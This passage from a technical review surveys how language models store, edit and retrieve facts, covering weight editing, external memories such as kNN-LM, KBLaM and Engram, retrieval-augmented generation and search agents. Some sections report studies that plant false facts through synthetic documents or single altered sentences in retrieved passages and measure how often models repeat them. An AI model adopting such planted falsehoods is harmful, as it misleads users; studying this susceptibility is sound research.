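*CRANE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems in Vision-R1, a model that reasons about images and normally puts its reasoning and its answer between separate markers. After editing with fine-tuning, LoRA or WISE, none of its outputs kept this format. The model also rejected some edits. For example, when shown a photograph of the central library of UNAM, a Mexican university, and told that it was Brasenose College, Oxford, the model identified the real building and answered accordingly. Teacher forcing hides both problems because the model does not write its own reasoning. However, rejecting a claim that contradicts the picture is arguably correct,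 so the broken format is the clearer sign of damage.

Longer reasoning doesn't always undo a planted fact. In *Believe It or Not*, Qwen3 32B was told to look for contradictions and reasoned for up to 1,200 tokens about claims it had learned from synthetic documents. This barely changed how often it accepted the claims. In one case it wrote that 350°F is the usual advice for cakes but still recommended 450°F.

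### When editing may still be useful

The evidence against editing is strongest for long sequences of edits. In the single-edit tests by Yang and colleagues, answers to unrelated questions mostly stayed intact. They also found that MEMIT worked best when it made all its edits in one batch. REVIVE's gains and AlphaEdit's results in mathematics suggest that better constraints on the weight change also help. Despite their results, Ren and colleagues say editing may still work under carefully controlled conditions or with better safeguards. Unlike retrieval, editing also adds no time to each answer.

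This evidence reasonably supports correcting a handful of facts together, if someone then checks the model's freely written answers and its score on a general test such as MMLU. There is little support for using current editors to keep a model up to date for years.

Editing is easier to justify as a research tool, because side effects matter less in a model that nobody relies on. A researcher can change one fact, keep the prompt the same and trace the effects through the network, as Benz and colleagues did with Elon Musk's birthplace. Such an experiment shows what changing a particular layer can do, but not where the model had stored the fact.

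## How can a model use a memory kept outside its main weights?

Developers can attach a separate memory to a model instead of editing its weights. The memory may hold pieces of text, triples, corrections or trained vectors. The kind of content largely determines who can change a fact and whether the facts have to fit a schema.

### Storing contexts and the words that followed

Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, built a memory from plain text. Their kNN-LM (k-nearest-neighbour language model) first runs a finished model over a text collection. For every token it saves a key, which is the vector the model computed for the preceding words, and a value, which is the token itself. When the model later continues a new text x, it computes a vector f(x) in the same way and finds the k closest keys. These neighbours vote on the next token y:

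p_kNN(y) ∝ Σ exp(−d(kᵢ, f(x))), summed over the neighbours whose value is y,

where d is the distance between two vectors. The system then mixes this vote with the model's own prediction:

p = λp_kNN + (1 − λ)p_LM.

Suppose the text is "Ronaldo was born in", the neighbours give "Funchal" a probability of 0.8, and the model gives it 0.1. With λ = 0.25, the combined probability is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.275. But if the model gave "Lisbon" 0.4 and the neighbours gave it 0, "Lisbon" would get 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3, and the top prediction would be wrong even though the memory held the right answer.

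The main experiment used a model with 247 million parameters, trained on 103 million tokens of Wikipedia. Adding a memory of the same text lowered its perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12. In another test, a model trained on 100 million tokens with a memory of 2.87 billion had a perplexity of 13.73, compared with 15.17 for the same kind of model trained on all 2.87 billion. Adding a memory doesn't change the weights, so it can't cause catastrophic forgetting. However, the memory needs an entry for every token. The keys for 2.87 billion tokens take up about 184 gigabytes, even when each is compressed to 64 bytes.

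Khandelwal and colleagues found that the memory helped most with rare patterns, such as names and facts. But *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) recovered 55% of the improvement in perplexity without retrieving anything, by combining predictions from two vectors inside the model. Lower perplexity is therefore only partial evidence that the model was looking up facts.

### Attaching a knowledge base

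*Facts as Experts* (2020) connects a BERT-style model to a knowledge base. It represents each triple using the model's learned entity vectors and stores the triples in a key-value memory, with the subject and relation as the key and the object as the value.

*KBLaM* (2024) attaches triples to a large language model that someone has already trained. An encoder turns each triple into a key and a value, which small learned layers then adapt to each attention layer. The tokens in a prompt can attend to the triples as well as to one another. Leaving out some details, the output of attention for token n is

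yₙ = Σₘ αₙₘṽₘ + Σᵢ αₙᵢvᵢ,

where ṽₘ is the value of triple m, vᵢ is the value of an earlier token i, and the weights α add up to 1. To move Ronaldo from Juventus to Manchester United, someone replaces one entry, and the model can read the new value without further training.

The triples don't attend to each other, which reduces computation. With M triples and N tokens, the amount of computation grows roughly as (M + N)N, so it still rises linearly with M. *AtlasKV* (2025) replaces M in this formula with a multiple of the cube root of M. If the knowledge base grew from a million triples to a billion, that part of the computation would then become 10 times larger instead of 1,000 times.

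These designs bring back the triple format, and *Facts as Experts* also brings back a knowledge base's fixed list of relations. *SR-KI* (2025), which follows KBLaM's design, encodes triples with a general sentence encoder, which could presumably handle a relation in any wording.

### Storing only the corrections

A memory can be much smaller if it holds only the facts the model gets wrong. Three designs from 2022 and 2023 differ mainly in how they determine whether a correction applies.

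SERAC, from the researchers who developed MEND, stores corrections as text outside the main model, which stays unchanged. A scope classifier estimates how likely a new question is to fall under each correction. If the best match is likely enough, a second, smaller model answers using the question and that correction. Otherwise, the original model answers.

GRACE makes this decision inside the network, using a codebook at one layer. Each key is the activation (hidden state) the model produced there for a corrected question, and each value is a vector trained to produce the new answer. If the activation for a new question lies within a key's radius, GRACE replaces the layer's output with that key's value. When two corrections with different answers lie close together, GRACE shrinks their radii.

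MeLLo, introduced with the MQuAKE benchmark, stores edited facts as sentences. The model breaks a question into steps. For each step, it gives a tentative answer, retrieves the most similar edited fact, and revises the answer if that fact contradicts it.

Suppose the memory contains the correction that Ronaldo plays for Manchester United. This should apply to "What team is CR7 on?" and also to "Which league does Ronaldo play in?", though the correction doesn't mention a league. It should not apply to "Who employed Ronaldo in 2019?" If the system misses a match, the model gives its outdated answer with no sign that a correction exists, while a false match can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. A looser matching threshold reduces missed matches but increases false ones. These errors affect only the questions concerned, and deleting a bad correction removes its effects, whereas damage from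 weight edits builds up over thousands of edits.

Dates make the decision harder. *Engram Injection* (2026) stored dated facts in removable sets of parameters and gave the model the current time separately. The method could delete individual facts, but it failed a test of 62 pairs of questions about the time before and after a change. Neither version of the method got any pair right, while putting the full history in the prompt got 59 right and retrieval got all 62.

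AI agents that keep notes between sessions have a similar problem. *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* (2026) had agents retrieve an old answer several times, gave them a verified correction, and tested which answer they followed. With the model Kimi K2.6, a remedy based on each memory's source raised accuracy by 8 to 18 percentage points, depending on the memory system. This suggests that agents often kept using the old answer, or notes derived from it, after the correction was in memory.

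### Training only part of a table

Memory layers, the trainable tables of keys and values that Berges and colleagues studied, look up only a few slots for each token. A new fact could therefore go into a few slots while the rest stay fixed. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, choose the slots with a formula that search engines use to find the distinctive words in a document:

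score(i) = [c(i) / Σⱼ c(j)] × log[(B + 1) / (bᵢ + 1)].

Here c(i) is how often the new text uses slot i, B is the number of batches in a sample of general text, and bᵢ is how many of those batches use the slot. With the 1,000 batches that Lin and colleagues used, a slot that accounts for 1% of the new text's lookups scores 0.069 if none of the general batches use it, and zero if all of them do. Training changes only the highest-scoring slots, which probably have less to do with grammar and other general skills.

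This method was tested on a model with 1.3 billion parameters and a table of a million slots. The model learned 1,000 facts from TriviaQA one after another, with several paraphrases of each, and each training step changed at most 500 slots. It learned the facts at least as well as models trained by the usual methods. Its score on Natural Questions, which measured forgetting, fell by 11%, compared with 71% for LoRA and 89% for training all the weights.

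Training every slot that the new text used caused more forgetting than training only the chosen slots. The sequence of single facts was a hard test for the ordinary methods, which learned better from a varied set of rewritten documents but still forgot more than the sparse method did. None of the compared methods used replay. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added memory layers to models trained without them and also found little forgetting.

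These tables fall between implicit and explicit methods. They are part of the weights, but a program can find the slots that a question uses, change those slots separately, or switch off the whole table. However, several facts can share a slot.

### Engram: looking up short phrases

DeepSeek's Engram, which Cheng and colleagues introduced in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, chooses its entries by the words alone. At each position it takes the last two or three tokens, such as those of "Miles Davis", and a fixed formula converts them into row numbers in a large table. The rows together form a vector e. Leaving out some rescaling, the model then computes a gate between 0 and 1 from e and its hidden state h:

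α = σ(h · W_K e / √d),

where d is the length of h. It adds αW_V e to the hidden state. The gate lets the model reduce the influence of a row that doesn't fit the context.

Engram uses a single table lookup to fetch some of the information about a name that other models assemble over several early layers. The hidden states for names at layer 5 of an Engram model were most similar to those at about layer 12 of a model without the table.

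Both models had 26.7 billion parameters, used 3.8 billion for each token and trained on the same 262 billion tokens. The Engram model, which kept 5.7 billion of its parameters in the table, scored 50.7% on TriviaQA, against 48.8% for the other model, and 19.4% on PopQA, against 19.2%. The gap was larger on BBH, a test of general reasoning, where it scored 55.9%, against 50.9%. Engram therefore seems to have changed where the model stored facts more than how many it could recall.

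With the table switched off, the model kept 29–44% of its scores on factual tests but 81–93% on reading comprehension. The model had never run without the table, so part of the loss may come from the disruption rather than from missing facts. Still, the gap between the two kinds of test is decent evidence that the table held many of the facts.

Large released models now use this design. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (DeepSeek, 2026) has 196 billion Engram parameters alongside 552 billion in the rest of the model. *Let the Gate Decide* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that setting these tables to zero reduced accuracy on PopQA from 52.4% to 15.6%. The model still gave well-formed answers, but more of them were factually wrong.

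Chen and colleagues also compressed the tables to about one bit per number. Scores fell by 6.2 points on questions about the least popular quarter of entities, but by only 1.5 on the most popular quarter. For example, the model correctly named Anthony Burgess as the author of *The Pianoplayers* before compression, but named Ellen Gilchrist afterward. The tables seem especially important for less popular entities.

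### Editing the table

Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *EngramEdit*, edited facts in LongCat-Flash-Lite, a model with similar tables, without changing its other weights. They first have the model reword the fact in several ways, because different words just before a name lead to different rows. They then find a change to the table's output that makes the model give the new answer for all the wordings. Finally, they spread this change over the rows by minimising

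‖AU − B‖² + Σⱼ λⱼ‖uⱼ‖².

The matrix A records which wordings use which rows, B contains the desired changes in output, and the rows of U are the updates uⱼ. The penalty λⱼ is higher for rows that other text uses often. If one wording uses a common row with a penalty of 0.09 and a rare row with a penalty of 0.01, the common row supplies about 10% of the desired change and the rare row 89%. Other sentences that use the common row are therefore barely affected.

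After 2,000 edits from CounterFact, made in successive batches, the results were:

| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 11.2% | 86.8% |
| Fine-tuning | 94.9% | 63.6% | 43.8% |
| MoEEdit, which edits ordinary weights | 99.1% | 67.1% | 63.5% |
| EngramEdit | 99.5% | 97.0% | 85.2% |

This is far less damage to similar subjects than weight edits usually cause. After 5,000 edits, the model also kept over 96% of its average score on six general tests. The comparison includes only editors that work with mixtures of experts, so it leaves out MEMIT and AlphaEdit.

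The remaining errors resemble those of a scope classifier. About 2% of new paraphrases used none of the rows changed for the fact, and these accounted for half of all paraphrase failures. Over 92% of new errors on unrelated questions involved at least one changed row.

On MQuAKE's multi-step questions, EngramEdit did about as well as fine-tuning when the model answered directly. When the model wrote out its reasoning, EngramEdit's accuracy was nearly three times that of the best other method. Once the model has written an intermediate name, it can use that name to retrieve the edited rows for the next step.

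### Models trained to look facts up

All the memories above can contradict facts in the main weights. Zhao and colleagues try to prevent the model from learning those facts. Their limited-memory language models write a query that names an entity and a relation, such as Napoleon and birthplace, and a program inserts the closest match from a database. Another language model built the database of 54.6 million triples from Wikipedia.

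The largest of these models had 382 million parameters. When it generated biographies, a separate source supported 31.9% of its claims, compared with 14.0% for a model of the same size trained on the same text without lookups. The figure for Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, was 34.0%.

Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-LMLM*, dropped the triples. Their store holds short pieces of text, each linked to its source document, and the model's hidden state serves as the query. A fact no longer has to fit a relation. The table compares models with 360 million parameters trained on Wikipedia:

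| Model | TriviaQA | PopQA (rare entities) | SimpleQA Verified | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.5% | 16.2% | 0.3% | 46.3% |
| With a store of triples | 15.6% | 26.6% | 5.6% | 47.4% |
| Co-LMLM | 31.4% | 46.5% | 21.2% | 47.4% |
| Co-LMLM with its store switched off | 6.0% | 13.5% | 0.7% | 27.4% |

Removing the triple format probably helped a lot, although Co-LMLM's store was also larger, with 240 million entries compared with 145 million. A version trained on web text scored 21.7% on SimpleQA Verified, above Claude Sonnet 4.5's published score. That is impressive for such a small model, but the benchmark is meant to measure what models know without looking anything up. On general language tests, the Wikipedia version averaged 1.2 points below the ordinary model, and the web version scored about the same as the ordinary model.

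Feldman and colleagues take the drop in the last row as proof that the facts moved out of the weights. A fairer test is to compare Co-LMLM without its store to the ordinary model, and the results are mixed. Co-LMLM recalled much less than the ordinary model on T-REx but scored only 2.7 points lower on PopQA, possibly because small models know so few obscure facts that there was little to remove. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some facts remain in their models' weights.

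Most of the web version's errors on PopQA came from retrieving the wrong entry, and fewer from not looking anything up. The model rarely misused the right entry once it had retrieved it. Forcing a lookup before each answer raised scores by up to 9.3 points, so part of the difficulty is learning when to look something up.

### Deleting, tracing and reasoning

Deleting an entry removes a fact only if the main weights don't also contain it. With kNN-LM or KBLaM, the weights may still contain the fact from the model's original training, and deleting a stored correction brings back the old answer.

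Limited-memory models do better at forgetting facts. In a test with 200 invented authors, researchers deleted the entries for 5% of the questions and answers. A statistical test then found no significant difference between the model's answers to those questions and the answers of a model that had never learned the facts, and the model's other abilities did not suffer. Real facts may be harder to delete because many documents repeat them, so someone would have to find every copy in the store. Co-LMLM's largest store has 2.2 billion entries.

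| What the memory holds | Can people delete one fact? | Can they trace an answer? | How does a stored fact enter reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text contexts (kNN-LM) | Yes, but the weights may still contain it | Partly, since the model's own prediction is mixed in | Only through the next word |
| Triples (KBLaM) | Yes, with the same problem | Partly, from the attention weights | Through the hidden states |
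| Corrections (SERAC, GRACE, MeLLo) | Yes, but the old answer returns | Yes, to the correction | In MeLLo, at each written step |
| Trained vectors (memory layers, Engram) | Not as a separate entry | No | Through the hidden states |
| Facts left out of training (limited-memory models) | Mostly | Yes; Co-LMLM also gives the document | As text inserted during writing |

Designs that supply a fact before the model finishes its computation are better suited to reasoning. kNN-LM changes the prediction only after the last layer, so a retrieved fact can't affect any intermediate step that the model doesn't write down. A limited-memory model could in principle look up a fact at every step, but Zhao and colleagues exclude multi-step questions from the scope of their method.

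Limited-memory models are the best of these designs for a system that must delete facts on request and show its sources. Their main weakness is that the largest one in these experiments has 382 million parameters, while Engram's unreadable tables already work in a model with hundreds of billions.

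## When does retrieving documents beat relying on stored knowledge?

Limited-memory models keep many facts out of their weights, but developers have to train them that way from the start. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) works with a model of any size that is already trained, because it only adds documents to the model's input. The facts stored in the model's weights therefore remain, and they may be more or less reliable than the documents.

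### From documents to an answer

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, introduced the term with a system that answers questions from Wikipedia. It works in five steps:

1. Split the documents into short passages. Wikipedia gave 21 million passages of 100 words each.
2. Convert each passage z into a vector d(z), called an embedding. The network that does this has learned to give similar vectors to a question and a passage that answers it.
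3. Convert the question x into a vector q(x), and find the passages with the highest dot product d(z) · q(x).
4. Add the top passages to the question.
5. Have the language model write the answer.

Lewis and colleagues add the passages one at a time and average the results. The probability of an answer y is

p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) p(y | x, z),

where p(z | x) is the weight of passage z, proportional to exp(d(z) · q(x)). Suppose someone asks where Ronaldo was born. The system gives a weight of 0.7 to a passage about Cristiano Ronaldo and 0.3 to one about the Brazilian Ronaldo. If the model gives "Funchal" a probability of 0.9 after reading the first passage and 0.1 after reading the second, the result is

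0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66.

Later systems usually put all the passages into one input instead. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) traces this to a 2021 system called FiD, which could draw on several passages at once.

Lewis and colleagues gave retrieved passages to BART, a model with 400 million parameters. It scored 68.0% on TriviaQA, while T5, with 11 billion parameters and no documents, scored 60.5%. BART still used its own knowledge, correctly answering 11.8% of the Natural Questions items for which no retrieved passage contained the answer.

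Lewis and colleagues trained the question encoder and BART together. An earlier system, REALM, learned its retriever during pretraining (*To Memorize or to Retrieve*, 2026) and had to recompute its passage index periodically as the retriever changed. RETRO also trained a language model to use retrieved text, but kept its retriever fixed. With a large enough text store, it could match bigger models without one. Zhang and colleagues point out that joint training is hard to apply to a model already in use, such as GPT-3, so researchers began attaching ready-made retrievers to fixed models.

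A question like the one about the calling code of Frida Kahlo's birthplace often needs more than one search, because the system has to find her birthplace before it can look up that town's calling code. IRCoT alternates between reasoning and retrieval. FLARE searches when the model has low confidence in the tokens it is generating, according to *Beyond Self-Knowledge* (2026). The method in *When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (2026) also chooses when to search. The paper attributes 41% of the method's improvement over searching at fixed intervals to cases where reasoning had stalled at a fact connecting two entities.

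### Rare and popular subjects

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) showed in *When Not to Trust Language Models* that retrieval can also make answers worse. They built PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions, from Wikidata triples with 16 relations, and measured each subject's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page. Without retrieved documents, GPT-3 answered 35% of the questions correctly, but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects. A model with 6 billion parameters scored 15% on those 4,000, so GPT-3's greater size helped little with obscure subjects.

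They then gave GPT-3 the top paragraph from a search of Wikipedia:

| Result for GPT-3 | Share of questions | Top paragraph contained the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right with and without retrieval | 24% | 83% |
| Right only with retrieval | 17% | 88% |
| Right only without retrieval | 10% | 14% |
| Wrong both times | 49% | 11% |

Retrieval raised accuracy by 7 points overall, but on one question in ten it turned a correct answer into a wrong one, usually because the search found the wrong paragraph. The losses offset the gains mainly on questions about popular subjects, which GPT-3 could already answer without retrieval.

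Mallen and colleagues therefore retrieved only when a subject's popularity was below a threshold. The best version, which also had GPT-3 write some background passages itself, scored 46.5%, 5.3 points more than the best method that treated all questions alike. However, the method needs a way to identify the subject and, because each relation has its own threshold, a list of relations. It would have no threshold for a relation missing from that list, such as who filled in for Bob Dylan.

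*Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) gives a more general rule, which is to retrieve when

P(finding the evidence) × P(answering correctly from it) > P(answering correctly from memory).

If a search succeeds 80% of the time and the model answers correctly in 90% of those cases, retrieval gives 72% accuracy. It would help a model that is right 50% of the time from memory and hurt one that is right 90% of the time. This estimate slightly undervalues retrieval, because a model can still answer from memory after a failed search.

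### Does this still hold for current models?

Models still know more about popular entities, though current models know much more than earlier ones. In a test by Giordano and Razniewski, GPT-5.4's triples covered 47% of the sources' facts about the 5% of entities with the most Wikidata statements, and 34% of those about the rest. *ADAM* (2025) tested knowledge of people's lives, and GPT-4 scored about 65% on the least popular people and above 90% on the most popular. Retrieval raised most scores for closed models above 95%, but didn't completely remove the gap between popular and less popular people.

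Retrieval improves accuracy less when a model already knows most of the answers. In *RARE* (2026), it raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy on general Wikipedia questions by only 7.1 points. But there are other reasons to use it. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also recommends retrieval when users need citations or when answers must come from an approved source, such as a company's internal wiki.

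Smaller models can still do worse with documents than without. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) separated the questions a 7-billion-parameter model had answered correctly from memory (18.5%) from the rest. Retrieval added 8.0 points on the unknown questions and cost 51.2 points on the known ones, for a net change of

0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2 = −3.0 points.

Even with the correct passages, the model lost 41.6 points on the questions it had known the answers to. Some of this loss may come from exact-match scoring. Stronger models seem to cope better. *IRB* (2026) found that when the search returned the wrong documents, models that knew the answer mostly kept to it, and reasoning models made fewer errors.

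Retrievers also have trouble with rare subjects. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) notes that embedding-based retrievers do much worse than BM25, an older keyword method, on simple questions about entities, and that they work mainly for entities common in their own training data. Mallen and colleagues also found BM25 better for the least popular subjects. A system that needs retrieval for obscure facts should probably combine embedding and keyword search.

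### Can a model tell when it needs to look something up?

In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) gave commercial models 200 questions about common knowledge and 200 about news from 17 and 18 November 2025, after the models' training had ended. Each model could use its company's search tool, and each question had "not enough information" as an option. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for at least 90% of the news questions and for only two of the 200 common-knowledge questions.

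Mistral Small used the search tool on only 39 of 191 news questions, but it answered 38 of those correctly. On 90 of the other 152, it chose "not enough information", so it apparently detected that it lacked the answer but still didn't search.

The good results depended partly on how the questions were worded. About 58% of the news questions contained a clue such as a year or the word "recent", but only one of the common-knowledge questions did. On a scale from −1 to 1, the two best models scored about 0.84 on news questions with such a clue and about 0.57 on those without. The test also leaves out the most difficult decisions, because a model could hardly have stored last week's news or failed to store textbook facts. Obscure older facts would be harder because a model may or may not have stored them.

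Models also search when searching cannot help. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a mix of ordinary questions and unanswerable ones, such as how many eggs tigers lay. Searching, mostly in Wikipedia, raised the average score of nine models on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but made them less likely to decline the unanswerable ones. Most of that drop came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, and the other eight declined only about 2.5 percentage points less often. With o4-mini, accuracy on answerable questions stopped improving after about seven searches, while the cost kept rising.

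Deciding when to search may not require elaborate methods. Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, compared 35 methods on six datasets. Simple estimates of a model's uncertainty gave similar accuracy to complex systems and were often more efficient.

### When a document contradicts the model

A retrieved document can correct an outdated fact or replace a correct one with an error. To study conflicts between documents and stored knowledge, researchers find out what a model answers without documents, then show it a passage with a different answer. The results depend on how the passage is written. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues swapped one name for another in existing passages and found that models kept their stored answer about 47% of the time. In 2024, Jian Xie and colleagues used fluent new passages, and models gave the passage's answer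 about 96% of the time.

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, attributes this difference to the clumsiness of the swapped passages, which still contained traces of the original answer. He tested newer models with 450 PopQA questions, each with one sentence giving a false answer of the right type, such as the wrong director for a film. The table shows how often the models gave the false answer:

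| Model | Sentence shown with the question | After the model had answered: obscure subjects | After the model had answered: popular subjects | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

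Models kept their answers more often when they had already stated them and the subject was popular. Instructions made the biggest difference for the three closed models. When told to use only the document, all five models gave the false answer every time. The last column comes from a smaller test of 100 questions, in which the prompt also warned that the document might contain errors.

These rates overstate how often a document overrode correct knowledge, because the models knew only 40–62% of the answers beforehand. But GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence about 98% of the time when the prompt simply reminded it of its earlier answer, whether that answer was right or wrong.

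Models told to ignore a passage can still be swayed by it when it is longer and more plausible. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) used questions on which real sources disagree, and identified each model's view by asking in several wordings. They then showed GPT-5.2 a passage and told it to answer from its own knowledge. It scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with its view, 33.7% when the passage made a plausible case for another answer, and 71.8% when the passage was absurd, such as one that attributed the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a dance party.

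GPT-5.2 had the opposite problem when told to use only the passage. It scored about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with ones that matched its stored knowledge. Since the questions have more than one defensible answer, switching to a plausible alternative isn't always an error, but it does show that the model can't reliably separate the passage from its stored knowledge.

Developers often tell a model to rely strictly on the retrieved documents, which can make it more likely to repeat their errors. *RAG-Stress* (2026) changed one statement in a passage and tested 15 models on questions they had answered correctly without the passage. Strict instructions made models adopt the false answer more often than softer ones did, by 14.0 and 9.7 percentage points in two comparisons. In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026), GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 abandoned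 about 56–57% of their correct answers when all the retrieved text was wrong. The result in *IRB* was more reassuring, probably because its test was milder. The search failed to find the right documents, but nobody had planted false ones.

Systems most need retrieval for facts that change over time, but *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models' answers about these facts were harder to change with context than their answers about fixed facts. Whether a fact changes over time predicted this resistance better than its popularity did. The correlation was modest, at 0.27, and came from older models, while the newer models in the table follow documents very readily.

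Some researchers have tried to control how much a model relies on a document versus a stored fact by adjusting attention heads that seem to favour one or the other. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes evidence that a head can switch roles when the conflict between the document and the stored fact changes slightly, so adjusting individual heads is unreliable.

### Retrieving from a graph

Ordinary retrieval finds passages that resemble the question. It works less well when the answer depends on connections across many documents, as in "Which people link these two companies?", or when the question is about the whole collection, as in "What are the main disputes in these reports?"

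GraphRAG, which Microsoft introduced in 2024, has a language model read every passage and list the entities and how they are related. It then groups closely connected entities and writes a summary of each group. It answers questions about one entity by retrieving that entity's neighbours in the graph and the related text, and questions about the whole collection by combining the summaries.

The relations usually aren't fixed in advance. Instead, the model describes each link in its own words, although a developer can specify which types of entity to look for. HippoRAG, a later system, builds its graph by open information extraction, so "plays for" and "signed with" may become separate relations, as with TextRunner. Separate relations do less harm here than in a database, because a language model reads the retrieved links and can treat the two phrases alike. Duplicate entities are a bigger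 problem, since a search that starts from "CR7" may miss links attached to "Cristiano Ronaldo".

*When to use Graphs in RAG* (2025) notes that GraphRAG often fails to beat ordinary RAG in practice. It attributes this partly to the benchmarks, whose questions are too simple and whose documents rarely come from a specialised field. *RAG vs. GraphRAG* (2025) tested both under the same conditions and recommends against treating them as mutually exclusive.

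GraphRAG also takes more computation than ordinary RAG, which only needs an embedding of each passage. With GraphRAG, a language model must process the entire collection before anyone asks a question, and then process new documents as they arrive. The graph is easiest to justify when the collection is fairly stable and people ask many questions that connect documents.

### Putting everything in the prompt

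Some models now accept about a million tokens, so a user can skip retrieval and put a small collection of documents in the prompt. This doesn't work for large collections, such as the Wikipedia passages that Lewis and colleagues indexed, which contain about 2.1 billion words.

When the material fits in the context window, the better choice depends on the model. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) compared giving models the top-ranked passages with giving them a random sample of the documents of the same total length. GPT-5 did about equally well with both, GPT-4o did better with the top-ranked passages, and GPT-4.1 did better with the random sample. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no difference at 50,000 tokens, but did 25 points better with the random sample at 90,000 and 6 points better at 200,000. o3-mini did better with the top-ranked passages at some lengths and with the random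 sample at others, so a difference at a single length may not mean much.

The type of question matters too. *Route Before Retrieve* (2026) summarises LaRA, a benchmark that tested 11 models on novels, papers and reports. Long prompts worked better for reasoning and comparison, while retrieval was more reliable when the model needed to recognise that the text contained no answer. *When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails* (2025) recommends long prompts when the evidence is spread evenly through the documents and retrieval when it is in a few places.

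The computation for attention grows with the square of the prompt's length, so a prompt ten times as long needs about 100 times as much, unless the system can reuse earlier work. *RAGSmith* (2025) describes a compromise in which a system retrieves passages first and reads the full text only when the passages seem insufficient. This reduces the computation for most questions, but it works only if the model detects that something is missing from the passages.

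## What does access to the live internet add?

Retrieval usually searches a collection that someone has chosen and indexed in advance. A model with access to the live internet can also find pages written after its knowledge cutoff, on almost any subject. It needs no schema because it can search for any relation in words, such as who filled in for Bob Dylan. But many of these pages are unchecked or out of date. A search for Ronaldo's club may return articles from 2020, when he played for Juventus. The model also has to write its own queries, which is hard when a question describes its subject only indirectly.

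### From pasted search results to browsing

Lazaridou, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2022) showed in *Internet-augmented language models through few-shot prompting for open-domain question answering* that a language model could use a search engine without further training. They sent each question to Google word for word and downloaded the top 20 pages. They then split the pages into six-sentence paragraphs and kept the 50 whose wording best matched the question. Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, wrote four answers from each paragraph, which gave 200 candidates per question.

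Search raised Gopher's score on Natural Questions only from 21.7% to 23.1% when the model generated a single answer. With 200 candidate answers and a rule that picked the most probable one, it scored 25.8% without search and 32.7% with it. A more elaborate rule for choosing among the candidates raised the score with search to 38.4%. Much of the benefit therefore came from using many paragraphs and choosing well among the answers.

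The question itself was often a poor search query. The 50 paragraphs contained the right answer for 85.0% of Natural Questions items, but for only 55.5% of HotpotQA items, which take several steps to answer. One HotpotQA question asks how Yeshahework Yilma's mother was related to the man who was Ethiopia's emperor from 1930 to 1974. A person would probably look up the mother and the emperor separately.

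In 2021, OpenAI had already trained a model, WebGPT, to browse the web itself, using fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lazaridou and colleagues considered this approach more intensive than their own, which works with almost any language model.

Neither Natural Questions nor HotpotQA was designed to test facts that change. Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023), in *FreshLLMs*, wrote FreshQA for this purpose and tested models on 500 of its questions on 26 April 2023. They put up to ten Google results in GPT-4's prompt, with the newest last, and graded the answers by hand. Any false or outdated statement made an answer wrong:

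| Type of question | Google's top result | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with search results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer never changes | 68.3% | 64.3% | 94.4% |
| Answer changes over several years | 46.4% | 4.0% | 77.6% |
| Answer changes within a year | 32.0% | 12.0% | 59.2% |
| Question contains a false assumption | 11.3% | 33.9% | 71.0% |
| All | 39.6% | 28.6% | 75.6% |

GPT-4's low scores without search partly reflect the strict grading, since it often gave an outdated answer with a warning or declined to answer. When only the main answer had to be right, search raised its overall score from 46.4% to 77.8%. The number of search results affected its score much more than their order did. Under strict grading, GPT-4 scored 61.4% with one result and 77.6% with 15. It still got about four in ten of the fastest-changing facts wrong, though the system made only one search per question.

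### Training a model to search

Current search agents choose their own queries and can search many times. Companies publish few details of how they train them, but Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, describe an open version based on Qwen2.5. It answers a question in a loop:

1. The model reasons in writing about what it needs to find out.
2. It writes a query between two special markers.
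3. A program detects the markers, runs the search and adds the top three passages to the text.
4. The model reasons about the passages, then either writes another query or gives its final answer. The program also ends the loop after a fixed number of rounds.

The model learns this by reinforcement learning. It attempts many questions and receives a reward r of 1 if its final answer exactly matches the expected one, and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the weights to maximise

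average r − β × KL(model, original model),

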